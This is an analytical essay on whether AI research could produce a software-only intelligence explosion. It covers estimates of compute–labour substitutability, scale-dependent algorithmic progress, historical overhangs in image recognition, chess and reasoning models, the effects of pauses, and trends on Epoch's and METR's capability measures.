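Davidson thinks σ is higher in AI research. His weaker reasons are that σ is hard to measure and that economists' data usually cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Both are reasons to distrust the estimates, but neither shows whether the estimates are too high or too low.

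Davidson also argues that σ rises when people have time to reorganise, and that millions of fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days. In an extreme case, which he accepts is not feasible, they could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and replace experiments with thought altogether. The example shows a weakness in the argument, because AI researchers run on chips too, and working through an experiment in thought would use far more compute than running it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of when AI can replace human researchers, leaves the division of compute among these competing uses to future research.

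The economic estimates concern the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. No one has observed such a laboratory, but if their median guess of six times as fast is right, σ must be above 0.7, because lower values do not allow a sixfold speed-up.

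Davidson makes a similar argument from his own judgement. He finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, because a laboratory with unlimited thought could find better ideas, stop failing experiments early and make all its code more efficient. Some of these gains, such as cutting wasted compute, can be made only once. The argument also comes close to assuming what is in dispute, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

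One route that avoids large experiments might also be enough for progress. AI researchers could, for example, improve the software that helps a model use tools, or set up a loop in which models produce better training data. But such routes may run out. In a test by METR that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. People kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact point where they levelled off deserves little weight.

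Davidson's best reply is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the number of experiments can grow even if compute is fixed. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and those need more compute as models grow. Davidson replies that past progress counts against this objection. For a decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

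Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, objects that a test on a few hundred modern chips is small next to a frontier training run but huge by the standards of a few years ago. Researchers may have managed with a smaller fraction of frontier compute only because their experiments kept growing in absolute size, and that growth would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

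Davidson concludes that σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore matter little early in an explosion. By his own formula, however, a thousand times as much thought would make research 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself, and their two models gave opposite answers. They assumed that a laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the laboratory should increase its compute per employee by a factor of 2^σ, which is no change if σ is 0 and a sixfold increase if σ is 2.6.

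They used 27 yearly observations of four laboratories between 2014 and 2024. With raw compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make the inputs perfect complements.

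The results diverge because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest models come to need 100 times as much, a frontier experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the period, laboratories shifted their spending from staff to compute. If the input is measured as raw compute, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as one would expect if compute can substitute for staff. If it is measured as frontier experiments, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

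The choice between the two decides whether an explosion is possible in their model. Let φ again be the effect of existing ideas on finding new ones, and λ the effect of research effort. If σ is above 1, software progress explodes when φ + λ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it explodes only when φ alone is above 1, and with φ that high, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 1, for example, AI would cause an explosion if σ is above 1 but not if σ is below 1.

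Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong value would not affect the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. The assumption is especially damaging to the frontier-experiment estimate because it fixes the number of such experiments, so only the number of staff can vary with prices.

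The raw-compute estimate is fragile too. It falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, and to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, with too much uncertainty to rule out a value below 1. They also note that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result. The change is some evidence for complements. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

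### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Davidson's reply about the past decade assumes that researchers kept finding better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests another explanation. An earlier study had estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. After allowing for improvements they did not test, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

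Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress when they varied the scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage grows to 352-fold if this trend is extended to the size of a typical notable model in 2023. Switching to the Chinchilla law's balance of model size and training text, which also matters more at large scale, adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

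Algorithms could appear to improve every year even if researchers discovered little, because old discoveries become more valuable as training runs grow. If compute stopped growing, that part of algorithmic progress would stop too.

Scale also affects which ideas researchers can find. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It offered little benefit when researchers tested it on small models in 2019 but became important as models grew. An AI researcher limited to small experiments might reject such an idea.

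The weak point is the extrapolation, because the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained for the comparison had only 29 million parameters, and they had to extend the trend to training runs many times larger. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap. Their work stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress. Josephson notes that this later stage of training often uses smaller models but many experiments, so its need for compute may be quite different.

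### When better algorithms wait for chips

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues take the dependence on scale to its extreme with the formula

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T.

| Training compute (T) | Algorithms (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
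| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 400 |

Raising A from 10 to 1,000 does not increase capability while T is 10. The unused algorithms are an overhang, and doubling compute then quadruples capability instead of doubling it. If AI researchers improved algorithms quickly while chips were scarce, capability could plateau and then jump, but the jump would require a sudden increase in compute. If T grew steadily, capability would also grow steadily, at twice the rate of T.

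The same appendix offers a good reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for ones that make the most of a fixed amount. If the supply of chips stopped growing, human or AI researchers would look for those algorithms instead, as academic researchers with small budgets already do.

DeepSeek provides some evidence that scarce compute encourages efficiency. American export controls limited its access to advanced chips, and it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train a version of Llama 3.1. But Josephson observes that the most important methods DeepSeek used work best at large scale, so the company still needed compute.

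The reply also does not justify forecasts that simply extend past trends. Chan and colleagues point out that software and compute grew together, so estimates of the returns to research may count gains as software progress when only rising compute made them possible. They still think researchers could get around the bottleneck, for example by extrapolating better from small experiments or by making progress without experiments.

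### Bottlenecks in other fields

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones asks how far AI could speed up research of any kind. He models research as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines, and assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget optimally among them. A 2019 study he co-wrote, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields, implies a σ of about 0.5 in the median field. But that study measured how people in a team complement one another, not how people complement machines.

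At that value, if machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at what they already do, progress would become only 2.25 times as fast. Many of those machines are microscopes or particle accelerators, and if AI could do only half of the machine tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. The gain is much larger if infinitely capable machines also take over people's research tasks. Progress would be 4 times as fast if they took over a quarter of those tasks, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90 per cent.

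Benjamin Jones expects the limits to be weak in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and strong in drug development and particle physics, where experiments matter more. AI research has features of both, since writing code takes little compute but testing an idea may take a large training run. His calculation also overstates the speedup when the supply of chips is fixed, because it assumes a laboratory can spend the money it saves on more of whatever is scarce. If thought and compute each take half the budget and σ is 0.5, free and unlimited thought would make research four times as fast when the laboratory can buy more compute, but only twice as fast when it cannot.

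### How large a software-only burst could be

Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate such a burst in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's compute then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
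|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Doublings of software per doubling of cumulative research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible further gain in efficiency | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |

They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten will. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from software and compute combined. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvements.

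Progress speeds up after the initial jump only if the value in the middle row of the table is above 1. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision, and raise it to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable. They then reduce it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because good ideas become scarcer. The result is only just above the threshold, and the adjustments rely heavily on judgement.

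Their simulation also assumes that σ is 1, although the low end of the initial speed-up allows for some bottleneck. This assumption matters because, in Davidson's formula for the speed limit, software can't improve six times as fast as usual unless σ is above about 0.72, so three years of progress in one would be impossible below that. Ten years of progress in one would require a σ above 0.81. These limits loosen if better algorithms reduce the compute that useful experiments need. In his earlier note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance of at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, which is about five years of progress at recent rates.

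### Experiments that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that both sides rely on less reliable data than most people realise. The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

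It would be hard to identify σ from such a survey, because doubling one input makes too little difference. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same compute, again with equal weights.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

Few managers could tell a 33 per cent gain from a 41 per cent gain. Questions about larger changes have other problems. Davidson and Houlden report interviews in which AI researchers expected to progress only 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. With equal weights, the slowdown would be 68 per cent at σ = 1 and 82 per cent at σ = 0.5. Either compute matters less than this function implies, or the researchers underestimated how much they depend on compute.

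A laboratory cannot increase its human staff a hundredfold, so Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI labour instead. A laboratory could give some teams 100 times as many AI agents as others while giving every team the same compute for experiments, not counting the chips that run the agents. If the teams with more agents made twice as much progress, compute would be a severe bottleneck, whereas ten times as much progress would support Davidson's view. Repeating the test with larger models would also show whether the need for experimental compute grows with model size, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

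## Whether AI has so far advanced in bursts

Until someone runs those experiments, AI's history is a rougher test. If progress stalls for lack of an input, the record should show plateaus that end in bursts when that input arrives.

### What counts as an overhang

An overhang can feed a burst only if the unused stock lasts until the missing input arrives. Chips keep for years, for example, but nobody can store much unused electricity. People must also be able to use the stock immediately, without first building new factories. And they must have lacked either the means or a reason to use it earlier; otherwise they would have drawn it down gradually.

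Most discussion of overhangs concerns computing. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that if software was the last part of human-level AI to be developed, computers would by then be cheap enough to run many copies of the AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this a "computing overhang" in 2012, and Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom also described a content overhang, in which an AI that learned to read well could quickly absorb everything people had put online.

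Large language models create a version of the computing overhang, because the chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while generating a token takes about two. Chips that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in three months could therefore generate 45 trillion in the next three, enough for more than half a million copies to each produce ten tokens a second. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the real number would be lower, but still large.

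### Image recognition in 2012

In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs had to name the objects in photographs. The winner's error rate was about 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011. It fell to 15 per cent in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network now known as AlexNet. Its basic design dated from the 1980s. They trained it on the contest's 1.2 million labelled images in less than a week, using two graphics cards made for video games.

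The 2012 result looks like an overhang, since researchers applied an old method to graphics chips that gamers had already paid for. But researchers had been training neural networks on such chips for about three years, so they had started to use the overhang before 2012. The jump was also modest. It was worth a little over four years of progress at the previous year's pace, well short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted, and that pace comes from only two earlier contests, which are too few to establish a trend.

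Progress also stayed fast afterwards. The winning error rate was below 4 per cent by 2015. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019. An overhang explains a jump, but not seven more years of rapid improvement. AlexNet's result probably mattered more because it drew researchers and money to a better method.

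### Chess on old computers

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) examines whether a better program could have won with much less hardware. Hippke ran Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs of its type, with less and less computing per move, and concluded that it would have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994.

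Hippke's rerun in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used better speed measurements and gave a revised date of 1997 for when home computers became fast enough to play at Kasparov's level. Stockfish started at a rating of 3,302 and fell to 2,802, slightly below Kasparov's level, with 1/256 of the computing power. The first halving lowered its rating by only 14 points, but the last one tested, on extremely slow hardware, lowered it by 335. Ordinary PC programs did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, roughly ten years after home computers had become fast enough.

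The rating of the best PC program rose in a fairly straight line from 1,631 in 1984, not in a burst, because the missing input was better programming, which arrived gradually.

The programmers of 1997 may not have been able to write Stockfish anyway. Its developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, which takes far more computing than playing one match, so a computer fast enough to run a program may be too slow to develop it. Hippke also tried the reverse experiment, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, and the old program lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. Faster hardware didn't make up for the older program, but we can't tell how large the gap was because it lost every game.

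### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe large gains over the following year. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to 25 per cent. They say such improvements came largely without larger training runs.

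This case fits the definition of an overhang better. Capable models and the chips to run them already existed, and the missing input was a training method. Rivals copied it quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds both a one-off jump in capabilities and a trend two to three times as fast as for earlier models. An overhang would produce such a jump. It could also explain the faster trend, if reasoning training began as a small share of laboratories' computing. Laboratories could then expand reasoning training faster than their total computing, but only until it took up a large share. If so, progress should eventually slow, but by November 2026 it had not visibly done so.

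### Would a pause store up a burst?

One objection to pausing AI development is that chips would pile up in the meantime, so progress would jump when the pause ended. In February 2023, OpenAI made the related argument that getting to advanced AI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff, because there would be less of a compute overhang. The standard reply is that chipmakers build to meet demand, so a pause would slow chip production too.

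Suppose the largest possible training run normally grows fourfold a year, and a pause forbids larger runs until year 2. In the bottom row, the chips available for training only double each year during the pause.

| Largest training run | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Pause, chip building continues | 1 | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| Pause, chip building slows | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

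If chip building continues during the pause, the run in year 2 is 16 times as large as the one before, and nobody gets to study a model of size 4 before someone trains one of size 16. If chip building slows, the run is only 4 times as large and development stays a year behind. Either way, the run is no larger than it would have been without the pause.

A memory plant takes at least two years to build, so plants already under construction would keep adding chips during a short pause. A long pause would discourage construction of new plants, although companies could still buy chips to serve customers with existing models. Research on small models might also continue and produce better algorithms to use when the pause ends, except for those whose value shows only at large scale.

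The overhang argument is therefore strongest against short pauses. Even then, a government able to enforce a pause could presumably also limit how fast training runs grew afterwards, which would spread out the jump.

### The record on the Epoch index

GPT-4 produced the clearest burst and plateau in recent scores. Released in March 2023, it scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Google's PaLM 2-L, released two months later, scored 115. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 then led for about a year. Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points, so the record had barely moved. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points either way, so the jump may have been smaller or larger.

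The lead has since changed hands 17 times, with smaller jumps and a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. This is the averaging described earlier, here across laboratories that release models at different times.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

| Record holder | Released | Score | Trend line |
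|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

Every record in the table except the last is within two points of the line. The last, Claude Fable 5.2, is six points above it, at the top edge of the range in which Epoch expected 90 per cent of new records to fall. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. Six points is about five months' progress at the previous rate, so the jump was noticeable but not enormous.

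Some of the excess may also come from the scale. Epoch revises old scores, and it raised GPT-6 Astra from 166 in September to 169 by November. It fitted the trend to data from 1 September, so if the whole top of the scale has moved up by three points, half the excess would disappear. The forum post *General capability* adds that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of the index, so a point near 170 may not represent the same gain as a point near 130. A change of slope could therefore partly reflect the method, although Epoch also found one on other measures.

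### New infrastructure or new methods?

Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration on its index to April 2024 and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Reasoning models arrived between the two dates. Infrastructure grew fairly steadily, so its growth doesn't explain the sudden changes of pace. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months.

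Chips could still have contributed, because sales grew especially fast in 2023 and many of those chips would have been in use by the following spring. That timing fits the April date better than the arrival of reasoning models does. But growth in chip sales then slowed while capabilities kept improving at the faster pace, so new methods better explain why the acceleration lasted.

Epoch's fourth measure, scores on the programming test WeirdML, supports this because it showed no acceleration. The test gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Better chips alone should have raised these scores too. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

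Methods and infrastructure are also hard to separate because reasoning models use more computing power each time they answer, so the new method made chips more valuable, as one would expect of complements. More recently, Latent Space described GPT-6 Astra as the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and as "lightly looped", meaning that it reuses some of its layers. Since the new data centres and the new design arrived in the same model, one can't tell from its scores how much each contributed.

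METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

### A product of S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as endless exponential growth. They model the time horizon as

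time horizon = γ1 · b · (1 + γ2 · r)

Here b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. The fit puts the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless a breakthrough starts another curve.

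Several S-curves multiplied together can look like steady growth. Suppose three parts of a technology each double every year until they reach their limits, which happens at a different time for each part. Their product grows eightfold a year at first, then fourfold, then twofold, and then stops. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which growth can only slow down. The fitted model can explain why progress sped up in 2024, which the theorem can't, because the model's factor (1 + γ2·r) hardly changes until reasoning improves.

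Their model fits the data more closely than METR's exponential curve, but they concede that the comparison is unfair. Their model has more parameters, and they measure errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR fitted its logarithm. The newest AI models dominate the result, because missing a three-hour horizon by a third counts for more than missing a four-minute horizon by a factor of ten.

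Later models offer a better test. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve with its inflection in June 2025, and such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-5, released that August, a horizon of three hours, which implies a ceiling of about six hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, but METR's range for it is 5 to 66 hours, so that result alone doesn't rule out the ceiling. Globaia puts the longest horizon by April at roughly 17 hours, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

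The two-curve model is harder to judge because its plateau was due only in mid-2026. So far there is little sign of it. The Epoch scores in November were high, and METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that between June and October, the length of the real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied.

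Ge and colleagues could answer that a new breakthrough, perhaps AI's growing role in research, has postponed the plateau. But if every continued rise counts as a new curve, no result could contradict the model. They need a way to identify a breakthrough before seeing the scores. They present the model as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast, and that more modest claim holds up better.

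### When the jump is in the measurement

A score can jump while the underlying skill improves smoothly, for example when a task has 20 steps and a model passes only if it gets every step right.

| Success rate at each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Whether AI has advanced in bursts was the main issue in a debate about emergent abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, on which small language models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring had caused most of these jumps. On one large set of tests, over 92 per cent of the reported cases appeared under two measures, neither of which gave partial credit. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave credit for each correct digit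 in arithmetic, the sudden rise became smooth.

In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that scores on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Some abilities may therefore have real thresholds, rather than apparent ones created by the scoring. A jump in scores can also matter in practice even when the underlying skill improves smoothly, because a customer who needs all 20 steps done correctly has little use for a model that completes 18.

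METR's time horizon can keep growing exponentially while accuracy levels off. If every step must succeed, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5 per cent the length is 138 steps, and at 99.75 per cent it is 277. The second gain in accuracy is half the first, but each doubles the task length. The same progress can therefore look like an S-curve when plotted as accuracy and an exponential when plotted as task length.

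The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lee's figures put GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes and o1's at 40, so much of that apparent leap was within the range where tasks differ little in difficulty.

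From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR's time horizon for AI models doubled about every three and a half months, compared with a long-run average of seven. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of METR's range, the horizon doubled every five months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks changes the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

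In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. If a design must reach a certain quality to be judged useful, the designs could have been improving for some time without changing the result, and the first useful ones would look like a sudden breakthrough.
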